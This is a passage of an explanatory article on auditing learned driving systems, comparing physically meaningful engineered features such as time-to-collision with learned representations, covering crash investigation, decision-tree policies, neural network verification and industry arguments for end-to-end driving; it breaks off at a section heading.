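# Interpretable Engineered Features versus Learned Representations for Auditing Agent Decisions

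## What it means to audit a learned driving system

A learned driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car, and that learned at least part of its behaviour from data. Older systems followed rules that programmers wrote. The learning happens in a neural network, a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training process tunes these numbers until the network's outputs match recorded human driving or earn a high score in simulation. Nobody decides what any one number stands for, so when an engineer, regulator or crash investigator wants to know why the car braked or didn't brake, there may be no line of code that explains it.

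One approach is to build the system around quantities that people already understand, such as the distance to the car ahead or the time left before a collision. The other is to let the network learn its own description of the road from camera images and find different ways to examine it. Engineers disagree about which approach makes a system's decisions easier to audit and certify, but carmakers have begun moving to learned systems before the question is settled. For more than two decades, developers mostly built driving software from separate, hand-tuned parts, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). In 2024, Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network running from the cameras to the vehicle's controls. Several other carmakers plan to do the same.

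### One braking decision in two designs

Take a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). In the same lane, 40 metres ahead, another car is doing 15 metres per second, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. Dividing the gap by this closing speed gives the time-to-collision (TTC), which is the time to impact if neither car changes speed:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed = 40 m ÷ (25 − 15) m/s = 4 s

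In those four seconds the rear car covers 100 metres and the front car 60, which closes the 40-metre gap between them. Gentle braking can still prevent a collision. Braking steadily at 1.25 metres per second squared would slow the rear car to 15 metres per second just as the gap closed, so braking slightly harder avoids contact, provided that it starts now and the car ahead holds its speed.

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls TTC the most used measure of how critical a traffic situation is, and credits it to a 1972 work by Hayward. The quantity also has legal standing. A UN regulation on emergency braking systems, which the European Union's legal database EUR-Lex carries, defines it as distance divided by relative speed "at an instant in time". Researchers use a more general version. For two road users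 A₁ and A₂ at time t, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) gives:

TTC(A₁, A₂, t) = min( { s ≥ 0 : d(p₁(t + s), p₂(t + s)) = 0 } ∪ {∞} )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the predicted positions of the two road users, d is the distance between them, and s is the number of seconds from now. TTC is the smallest s at which the predicted positions meet, or infinity if they never do. The analyst has to choose the motion model used to predict the positions. If the model assumes constant speed in a single lane, TTC reduces to the simple division above, and the answer of 4 seconds becomes wrong as soon as the car ahead brakes.

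Two parts of the software matter most for what the car does next. The *controller*, which machine-learning researchers also call the policy, turns its inputs into an action such as braking or steering. The *planner* chooses the car's path over the next few seconds.

A *modular system* splits the work into perception, prediction, planning and control, and passes defined data from each stage to the next. In the example, perception takes in signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) and outputs a list entry for a car in this lane, 40 metres ahead, moving at 15 metres per second. Prediction adds where that car will probably be over the next several seconds. The planner compares options and picks one, such as staying in lane and slowing to 15 metres per second, and the control stage converts that plan into brake pressure. Real systems have more modules than this. Stanley, the car that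 won a 2005 driverless vehicle race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had about thirty modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020).

An engineer can read a value with a known meaning at every interface between modules. If the car failed to brake, the engineer can check whether perception missed the other car, whether prediction put it in the wrong lane, or whether the planner chose badly despite having good information. But, as Tampuu and colleagues note, later modules cannot recover information that an interface leaves out, such as the details lost when perception reduces a vehicle to a three-dimensional box.

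An *end-to-end model* is one network trained as a whole to go from sensor data to a driving decision. It takes in camera frames, usually with the car's own speed and route, and many layers of arithmetic turn these into a steering and acceleration command or a short path. As the gap closes, the image of the car ahead grows slightly from frame to frame, and something in that pattern leads to a braking command. The figures of 40 metres and 4 seconds need not occur anywhere in the network. It may compute an equivalent of them, or it may respond mostly to the other car's brake lights, and an observer cannot tell which from the braking alone. The whole network is the controller in this design, and any planning happens somewhere inside it. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) notes that in practice engineers often keep the last control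 stage separate and use the network only for perception and planning.

The two designs tend to give a controller different kinds of information. An *engineered feature* is an input that people defined with a stated physical meaning, such as gap, closing speed or time to collision (TTC). A *learned representation* is the set of internal numbers that a network computes from raw data, without anyone having specified what those numbers mean.

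Current systems blur this contrast. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the term "end-to-end" as overloaded. In its narrowest use it means a network that goes straight from camera to steering, but many recent systems described as end-to-end keep a good deal of internal structure, such as grids of occupied space, vectors that represent individual road users, and safety filters on the output. The network in DeepDriving, an early example, predicted "affordances" rather than driving commands. Affordances are quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, that bear directly on what a driver can do. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if training couples all its parts to the final driving action, however many intermediate steps it has. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether a system contains named quantities.

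### What an auditor asks

An audit examines why a system decided as it did and whether it would decide acceptably in other situations. In practice, it covers three questions, and good evidence on one can be poor evidence on another.

An auditor may want to know what caused a decision, such as why the car braked at a time-to-collision (TTC) of 4 seconds. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system traceable if an external auditor can follow the causal chain from input to output. In their view, no system that relies on a black box qualifies, and even a system made only of readable parts can fail if it is too large to follow. They distinguish traceability from explainability, where the system outputs an explanation alongside its decision. That explanation may not match the process that produced the decision. For example, a dashboard could show "braking for car ahead" when the network had responded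 to a shadow on the road.

A *faithful* explanation names what actually caused the decision. An auditor can test for this by changing the supposed cause and running the system again, for example by removing the car from the scene, leaving the shadow, and seeing whether the braking stops. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that methods that highlight the most influential parts of an input do not establish causation, since researchers can often alter the highlighted features without changing the output.

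One question in an audit is how the controller behaves over the whole range of conditions. Tracing a single decision doesn't show how the car will behave in rain, near a motorcycle or at a closing speed of 30 metres per second. The auditor needs to find the boundary at which the car starts to brake, in terms of gap, speed, road surface and type of road user, and any cases inside that boundary where it fails to brake. Researchers call an explanation of a single decision local and one that covers the entire model global. Anyone approving a fleet needs a global explanation, because most of the situations that matter have not happened yet.

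Part of auditing a driving system is checking whether its records let an outsider reconstruct an incident. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the NTSB, the US agency that examines transport accidents, drew on data stored by the driving system. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it kept tracking her without correctly predicting her path. It registered that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent it with the braking it was allowed to use. The system was designed not to use emergency braking just to reduce the severity of a crash. It relied on the human operator to intervene, but she had been looking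 down towards her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

The investigators could account for the roughly 4.4 seconds between detection and alarm because the system had produced and saved separate outputs for object type and predicted path. However, a list of changing labels does not explain why the classifier changed them.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that grades records of this kind on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 requires a device that can play back the surroundings of an accident. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors and brakes. Level 3 adds high-level decisions to the log, level 4 adds the reasons for them, and level 5 adds tools that help investigators visualise all of this. A car can reach level 2 whatever its design. Level 4 is harder because it requires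 access to the control system's internal processes. A network with no named intermediate steps produces a decision that can be logged, but no reason in a form that an investigator could read.

Sometimes an investigator only needs to establish whether the human or the software was in control, which doesn't require knowing how the software reaches its decisions. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes such a case.

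### Audit and certification

Certification is formal approval, or a finding of conformity, against a safety standard or regulation. It overlaps with audit but is not the same. Winfield and colleagues treat safety certifiers and accident investigators as separate audiences, and a system that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. Investigators want to know what happened before the crash and, ideally, what decisions the system made internally. Certifiers want evidence that the developer has verified the system ("is this system right?") and validated it ("is this the right system?"). At a minimum, this evidence consists of documents, including a technical specification. More demanding levels may require source code and, for systems that learn, details of the training data's contents and origin.

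A car can therefore have approval even though nobody can explain a particular braking decision. A controller simple enough to read on one page may still not deserve approval if reading it shows that it brakes too late.

Regulators use the word "audit" more narrowly. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems and to demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. That audit covers the company's procedures, so an inspector could do it thoroughly without examining what caused any particular braking decision. A safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, addresses the vehicle itself, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on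 automated driving systems* lists it as a separate requirement of the draft.

### Four places for a physical quantity

When engineers say that a driving system "uses" time-to-collision (TTC), they may mean any of four arrangements, some much more useful to an auditor than others. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen on the road if the TTC value were wrong, for example if a fault changed it from the correct 4 seconds to 8.

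| Where the TTC sits | What happens in the braking example | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The controller receives the TTC and acts on it | The car may brake late |
| Intermediate output | The network estimates the TTC on the way from images to braking command | The car may brake late, but only if the rest of the network draws on the estimate |
| Check or score | A separate program computes the TTC for the chosen action, then blocks the action or grades it | The controller's choice stays the same; a needed veto may not come, or a bad plan may get a good grade |
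| Log | A recorder stores the TTC | Nothing changes on the road; an investigator is misled later |

An input reaches the controller, although a controller with many other inputs may give it little weight. Intermediate outputs, such as DeepDriving's affordances and the object labels in the Tempe crash, need more care. In a modular system, the next stage uses these values by design. In a large network, the estimate may come from a side branch that feeds only a display, while the braking command is computed along another path. The displayed estimate could then be accurate without affecting the decision.

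A check works from outside the network. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe checks of this type, in which a readable program monitors an opaque one as it runs and tests whether its output is safe. Such a monitor can limit what the car does even if no one understands the network. A score that engineers compute after a test drive does not directly limit the car, but they may use it to decide whether to release the software.

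The new UN rules require a data storage system that keeps safety-relevant data available for oversight. A stored time-to-collision (TTC) value helps an investigator reconstruct the scene. It is evidence of why the car acted as it did only if the controller had the same value at the time, and a recorder can calculate TTC from radar data that the controller never received.

The same quantity can appear in several of these places in one car, and its values can differ because they come from different sensors or motion models.

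There are three views on where physical quantities such as gaps, speeds and times belong in a learned driving system. Supporters of engineered features want the controller to base its decisions on these quantities, so that an auditor can restate any decision in terms of them. Supporters of learned representations argue that any fixed list of features discards information needed for safe driving, and they would rather examine the trained network and test how it behaves. Supporters of a combination let the network learn its own representation, but have it produce named quantities at intermediate stages and check its output in physical units.

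## The case for physically meaningful inputs

The best-known argument for readable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). When a decision has serious consequences, she urges developers to build a model that people can follow from the start, instead of training an opaque model and adding a second one to explain it. Her examples come from criminal justice, medicine and electricity supply, but the reasoning applies just as well to a braking decision.

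Her central point is that an explanation simpler than the opaque model it describes can't be completely faithful to it. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for 10% of decisions, and the user can't tell which ones.

An explanation can also match the outputs well and still be wrong about the cause. US courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But Rudin points out that age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so the fitted model could depend on race even if COMPAS did not. Similarly, a rule about TTC fitted to a network's braking record could be misleading if the network had responded to brake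 lights instead.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models perform worse, at least for data that already consists of meaningful features. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But reading the results exposed problems in the data, and fixing those brought significant improvements. A model with three rules about age and past crimes is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

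She grants that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, where interpretability is also harder to define. A car that relies on cameras can't avoid this problem, so people who apply the argument to driving usually propose that an opaque network handle perception and report quantities such as gap and speed, and that a readable controller decide what to do with them. Bellone, Sell and Soe (2025), in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, recommend this split, with rule-based lane changes as an example, and concede that a car made only of readable parts is probably impractical. Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt's *Validation by Design*, a project with funding from Audi, similarly aims to use deep learning to find interpretable features for classifiers that engineers can validate. Supporters of learned representations think this division sacrifices too much driving performance, but it gives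 an auditor a controller with few inputs, each in known units.

### Reading the rule

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A hand-made one for braking might test whether the gap is under 50 metres, then whether the closing speed is above 8 metres per second, and output "brake" if both answers are yes. With a car 40 metres ahead and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the tree's output is to brake, and the two answers are the complete reason for that output.

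Decision trees are awkward to train for driving. Reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error, normally makes small adjustments to a network's parameters and uses the resulting small changes in output to guide the next adjustment. This doesn't work with a hard yes-or-no question, because the output stays the same until the answer flips. Researchers have often trained a network first and then fitted a tree to approximate its behaviour. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained the tree directly in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*.

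At each branching point, their method starts from a soft question that weighs all the inputs and returns a probability of taking the left branch:

y = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w holds a weight for each, b is a threshold, and α sets how sharply the probability changes near the threshold. Before the tree acts, the method discards every input except the one with the largest weight and rounds the probability to a yes or a no. In the researchers' small example, the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 2 and 1, and b and α both equal 1. The first input has the larger weight, so the calculation becomes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which gives a probability of 0.95 and rounds to yes. An engineer can rewrite the question as "is the first input greater than 0.5?"

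The training process treats the rounding as if it were smooth when calculating weight updates, so the same tree is used for both training and driving. Each branch ends in a short formula for steering or acceleration, such as a constant plus a multiple of one car's speed and a multiple of another's position.

Rounding during training mattered a great deal. On a lane-keeping task, a soft tree scored 464.7, but converting it to hard questions only after training lowered its score to −43,526.

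Paleja and colleagues compared their trees with ordinary neural networks of three sizes on four simulated driving tasks. In one, the controller steers along a curving lane. In the others, it drives one vehicle among simulated human drivers and must keep traffic flowing on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring, or a figure-of-eight where vehicles cross paths. The table shows mean scores over five training runs (higher is better), with the number of adjustable values in brackets.

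| Task | Tree with two inputs per formula | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping | 458.5 (125) | 474.7 (127) | 467.9 (407) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Single-lane ring | 121.9 (125) | 121.8 (151) | 121.8 (709) | 121.7 (77,569) |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,280.4 (205) | 646.4 (221) | 1,239.5 (3,266) | 1,011.9 (83,458) |
| Figure-of-eight | 1,088.6 (125) | 868.4 (103) | 1,077.7 (1,021) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

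The results support rough parity between trees and networks, which is impressive given that the tree has hundreds of times fewer adjustable values than the largest network. The headline claim that trees beat networks by up to 33% comes from the multi-lane ring and compares the tree with the average of the three networks. Two of those networks did badly there, with scores that varied widely between training runs. The tree's lead over the best of the three is about 3%. In lane-keeping and on the figure-of-eight, the largest network did slightly better than the tree.

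A tree of this size has 16 leaves, so any decision takes four comparisons and one short formula. On the single-lane ring, the controller receives 44 numbers (a position and a speed for each of 22 vehicles), and an auditor can still restate any of its decisions in a line or two. However, these inputs are exact values from the simulator, and they don't include TTC. The researchers had planned to study whether people can follow the trees but had not yet done so. They also note that harder tasks may need larger trees, which ordinary users would struggle to read.

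### A hidden fault in Pong

The clearest case of a readable rule exposing a fault comes from SCoBots, the game-playing agents introduced in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024). A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on screen and their positions. It uses formulas chosen by people to compute relations such as distance and speed. A small network learns to act on these relations, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree. On nine Atari games, SCoBots did at least as well as deep agents that learned from the screen images, although SCoBots were given near-perfect object positions from the game's memory.

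In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The SCoBot's tree chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and it largely ignored the ball. This worked because the built-in opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation above 99%.

To check, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. Nobody had known of this problem, even though the game was very familiar. The standard diagnostic, which maps the image regions that most influence an agent, had not revealed it in the deep agents because the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. After the researchers deleted the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrained it, the new agent could play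 with the opponent visible or invisible.

The SCoBot learned a shortcut despite its named inputs, and it failed the same test as the deep agents. But the researchers could work out from its tree which test to run, and they could delete the input behind the shortcut. A driving controller could learn a similar shortcut, such as braking when a car in the next lane does. If the controller works from camera images, an engineer has no single input to remove.

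### Sweeping the inputs

An auditor can check a controller by reading its rule only if the rule is short. If the controller is too complicated to read but has few inputs, the auditor can run it on every combination of input values and examine the results.

Suppose a braking controller takes only gap and closing speed as inputs. Dividing the gap into 1-metre steps up to 200 metres, and the closing speed into steps of 0.2 metres per second up to 40, gives 200 levels each, or 40,000 combinations. A computer that evaluates a million cases a second can check them all in 0.04 seconds. The auditor can then plot the braking boundary, and any failures inside it, on a single map.

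Each added input multiplies the number of cases to test. Ten inputs at only 20 levels each give 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³ cases, which would take the same computer about four months. Twenty levels is also coarse, since it means one test every 10 metres over a 200-metre range. At 200 levels per input, a thousand such computers could cover six inputs in under a day and seven in about five months, but eight would take 81 years. Enumeration therefore becomes impractical somewhere between six and ten inputs, depending on how fine a grid the auditor needs.

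Camera images are far outside this range. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values. Even if each value could only be on or off, the number of possible images would have more than 236,000 digits. Nearly all of these images would be noise, and the ones that show roads have no simple description that an auditor could use to step through them.

A controller can be readable even when it has too many input combinations to test. The single-lane ring tree has 44 inputs, which at 20 levels each would give about 10⁵⁷ cases, but an auditor can follow its branches without trying any of them. A sweep also leaves the values between those levels untested. A controller might brake at 40 metres and at 41 metres but not at 40.5. A tree's thresholds would reveal this, but for a neural network the auditor would need a proof to rule it out.

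### Proving a property of a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

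The system's inputs all have a stated meaning: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The time to loss of vertical separation, which is related to TTC, and the previous advice determine which of the 45 networks is used. The chosen network receives only the other five inputs. Each network has 300 internal nodes in six layers and scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these can't rule out a fault between the tested points.

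Reluplex proves a property by searching for a violation of it. For example, to check that a network never answers "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead, the solver looks for values that satisfy the permitted input ranges, the network's arithmetic and the forbidden answer together. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exist, the requirement holds for every input in those ranges.

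The nodes make the problem difficult because each one computes max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Fixing which nodes pass values on and which return zero would leave only linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex method handles well. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by treating each node's values before and after the max step as separate variables and allowing them to temporarily violate the max relationship.

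A tiny network whose output equals its input illustrates how Reluplex works. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with every value at zero. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5, which requires one hidden node to output 0.5. That node's value before the max step is still zero, so the solver raises it to 0.5 too. This forces the network's input to 0.5 and the other hidden node's value before the max step to −0.5. The max step turns −0.5 into zero, which matches that node's current output. All the constraints now hold, and the solver did not have to assume that any node was on or off. It did have to make such assumptions for the ACAS Xu networks, but fixing about 10% of the nodes as on or off often determined the rest.

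The researchers checked ten properties:

- Six held on every network tested. Two of these concerned an intruder directly ahead, and in the specified situations none of the 42 networks ever answered "clear of conflict".
- One held on 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four.
- One was too hard for the solver, which ran out of time on the only network tested.
- One failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice.
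- One failed outright. With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or answer "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, the solver found an input for which it did neither.

This counterexample confirmed a discrepancy that had already come up in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

The proofs have limits. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks that keep the error small but don't strictly guarantee a correct result. More importantly, each property concerns a single piece of advice, and the researchers left for later whether following the advice avoids collisions. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) cites a 2022 paper that examined the networks in closed loop, where each piece of advice affects what happens next. Its title begins *Neural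 Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. True statements about individual decisions were not enough to make the system safe.

### When the input is a camera image

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, the type most often used for images, and other methods now handle networks hundreds of times larger than those in ACAS Xu. Specifying which inputs a proof should cover is now a harder problem than network size. For a controller with named inputs, an engineer can write "gap from 10 to 100 metres, closing speed from 0 to 30 metres per second", but nobody can write down a comparable range for all images that show a car 40 metres ahead.

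Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, faced this problem with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance from the centre line and its heading error. The network sees a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels, but even that has 128 values. To reduce the number of inputs, they trained a second network, a generator, to produce a plausible runway image from the two state numbers and two others that represent variations such as the visibility of the painted dashes. They then joined the generator to the controller and divided the possible states into 16,384 cells.

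They could then prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states, and that it settles near the centre line within 16 seconds. But both guarantees cover only images the generator can produce. The researchers trained it on 10,000 simulator images of a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and had to narrow its settings because it often produced flawed images at the extremes. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes such generators as the state of the art, and finds no established way to model the range of images a real camera might produce.

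The best recent evidence against this pessimism comes from Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. At many points along a route, they rendered one clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun, all from the same camera position. They then covered every blend of the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

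Thousands of pixel values now depend on the single number s. Bound propagation takes the range of s through the network's layers and computes a range that the steering output can't leave. The largest network had 101,888 nodes. On one road, ten strengths of fog at each of 133 points would give 10¹³³ combinations, but the calculation took only a few minutes.

On a simulated highway, the method's verdicts matched the test drives. On a second road with tighter corners, the method showed that a network trained only in clear weather had its largest steering error at partial strength (s = 0.41 for fog and s = 0.60 for low sun). The network would have passed a check of the full-strength images alone, although the car left its lane in both conditions. The method also did not certify two cases in which the car drove well, because it allows the fog or darkness to vary from point to point along the road.

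Proofs about image-based controllers are therefore possible, but these cover only blends of paired images for a car steering at a constant 20 miles per hour. They do not cover rain, which the researchers tried and abandoned, or a pedestrian stepping out. Ghalan and colleagues see modelling disturbances, rather than the mathematics, as the limiting factor.

### Recent work on driving controllers

With physical inputs, researchers can now prove broader claims about car-following. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents a method that checks a learned controller and repairs it where the check fails. One test used adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In every run, the method certified safety for an unlimited time, accounting for how each action affects later situations. In one run, its repairs stayed close to the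 boundary of the states from which the controller can no longer guarantee safety, so most of the learned behaviour was unchanged.

Recent work with decision trees has mostly dealt with part of the driving task. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program called a shield keeps a car on a simulated highway at least 20 metres from other vehicles. Decision trees describe the shield's rule in named quantities, such as the distance to the closest vehicle in the same lane. They show an auditor when the shield will intervene, but not why the driving controller chose its original action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports converting an opaque controller into a small tree that kept the controller's 100% success rate. It mentions driving only as a possible future use, with a tree as a readable safety layer on top of neural perception.

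### Opaque networks with named inputs

A deep network's reasoning can be hard to follow even when its inputs have clear meanings, because it can mix inputs such as gap and speed over many layers until none of its internal numbers has an obvious meaning. Delfosse and colleagues found that networks can also reconstruct quantities they weren't given. When they removed relations such as distances and left only the properties of individual objects, agents that used a network did significantly worse on only one of nine games. Decision trees, which could not work out the relations themselves, did worse on six. Deleting an input from a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the information is gone, because the remaining inputs may imply it.

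This objection is strong against reading a network but much weaker against sweeps and proofs, which don't depend on understanding the internal steps. Katz, Barrett and colleagues consider large networks incomprehensible to humans, but they could still prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks because the inputs and outputs had known meanings and ranges. An auditor with such a proof knows what the controller will do throughout the range, but not why. To know why, the auditor also needs a readable rule at the end, like the SCoBots' trees.

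A readable rule may still depend on inputs that are hard to interpret. De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, built a lane-change detector in which neural networks learn to reconstruct driving signals and explicit rules detect lane changes from the size of the reconstruction errors. An engineer can read the thresholds and adjust them to trade accuracy against earlier detection. But each threshold applies to a network's error, which has no direct physical meaning.

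All of these methods also take the inputs as given. A proof that the car brakes correctly at a gap of 40 metres doesn't help if the perception system measures that gap as 80. Even an accurately measured quantity can be misleading.

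## The case for learned representations

Supporters of learned representations start by objecting that an engineer's list of quantities may omit something a good driver would use, even if every quantity on it is accurate.

Wayve, a London company that sells driving software to carmakers, and Tesla, which develops its own, make this case most openly. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive Alex Kendall describes replacing hand-engineered components with one network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, gave similar reasons in a talk transcribed in CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025).

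### What a list leaves out

Suppose two pedestrians stand at the kerb 40 metres ahead, one watching the approaching car and the other looking at a phone. A perception system that reports type, position and speed produces the same entry for both. Suppose also that pedestrians who are watching the car step out once in 5,000 encounters, and those looking at a phone once in 50. If both kinds are equally common, a controller that works from these entries can only estimate a risk of about 1 in 100 for each pedestrian. It has to slow down for both or for neither, while a controller that works from the image could slow down only for the one looking at a phone.

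The argument holds for any list of features. Let x be the camera images and f(x) the list that engineers extract from them. A network that receives x could compute f(x) and then apply any rule that uses the list, so the best possible controller with access to x is at least as good as the best one with access only to f(x). It is strictly better when two scenes produce the same list but require different actions.

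Supporters of learned representations reply that engineers could add gaze direction to the list but would never finish adding features. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street the car should slow down because a child may follow the ball, but on a motorway sudden braking may be more dangerous than hitting it. The perception team has to add "ball" to the objects it detects, and the control team then has to weight it differently depending on the type of road. A list of object locations also leaves out cues that don't belong to a visible object, such as a hidden car's headlights reflecting off other surfaces at night.

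Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, accepts this argument even though Waymo's cars keep a list of objects. He says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can "just enumerate a set of variables" sufficient for good driving. The article speculates that Waymo's software describes each object by a learned string of numbers, which for a pedestrian might include the position of the head, arms and legs.

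Elluswamy adds that even when engineers have the right quantities, they struggle to write down how to weigh them. His example is a puddle on a two-way road. Driving around it means entering the oncoming lane, which a car should normally avoid, but the road ahead is visibly clear. In another clip, the car waits for the last of several chickens to cross, and in a third it reverses and drives around geese that are standing still.

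In his most striking clip, a car ahead spins out on a highway, hits the barrier and bounces back. The Tesla starts braking at roughly 4 metres per second squared before the other car reaches the barrier. A TTC based on constant velocity would have missed the danger at that moment because it doesn't account for the bounce. Tesla chose these clips, so they show what the network can do but not how reliably it does it.

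The mathematical argument has the same limit, because it concerns the best possible controller, which training may not find. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input from a Tesla's cameras and other sensors comes to about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network must reduce to two tokens for the next steering and acceleration. He acknowledges the risk of learning spurious correlations, and says Tesla counters it by selecting rare and varied situations from its customers' driving. A driving network could ignore a pedestrian's gaze, as the Pong agents largely ignored the ball, so an auditor can't assume the network uses a cue merely because the cue is in the image.

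### Errors between stages

The second argument is that errors accumulate as they pass from one module to the next, as Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) explain in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. If four modules are each right 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the chain is right about 96% of the time (0.99⁴).

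Interfaces can also discard uncertainty. Suppose a detector gives an object a 55% chance of being a plastic bag and a 45% chance of being a crouching child. If the interface passes on only the likelier label, the planner receives "plastic bag" and has no reason to brake. Elluswamy calls the interface between perception and planning "very lossy" for reasons like this, and says passing uncertainty through a whole modular system is very hard.

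A perception module trained by itself is rewarded for detecting every object equally well, as Tampuu and colleagues note, although nearby moving objects matter most to a driver. End-to-end training addresses this by using the error in the final driving decision to adjust the entire network. If the car brakes too late because an early layer blurred two pedestrians together, training adjusts that layer. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies this joint optimisation of perception and planning as the main benefit over modular systems.

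But modules can be trained jointly without being removed, as Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out in the same Understanding AI article. Accumulated errors are therefore a good reason to train the modules together, but a much weaker reason to give up named quantities. Kendall thinks that combining a rule-based system with a learned one often gets the worst of both or just adds cost and complexity.

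It is also unclear how much each module helps or hurts. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, 2024) reported that researchers had built end-to-end systems with many combinations of modules, but nobody had systematically analysed which were necessary.

### Judging a car by its driving

If the controller has no readable rule, an auditor needs another basis for trusting it. Kendall considers it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be "strictly interpretable", meaning that someone could point to the one line of code that caused an outcome. He says good tools now exist for understanding how networks reach decisions, a claim that depends on how well researchers can read networks after training. Wayve wants to base its argument for safety on how the car drives, which he calls a "behavioral safety case".

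Elluswamy's position is similar. Tesla's engineers can prompt the driving network to output the objects it detects, the road boundaries or an explanation in plain language, and they use these outputs for debugging. But he describes everything except the control actions as auxiliary, so these outputs may have no influence on the braking.

A behavioural argument depends on good tests, and Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest of the problems he discusses. In an *open-loop* test, engineers compare a planner's proposed path with what a human driver did in a recording. The planner's choices don't affect what happens next, so a small steering error never carries the car towards the edge of the lane, as it could in a closed-loop test. Elluswamy warns that a network can look excellent in open-loop tests and still drive badly.

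### Do end-to-end systems drive better?

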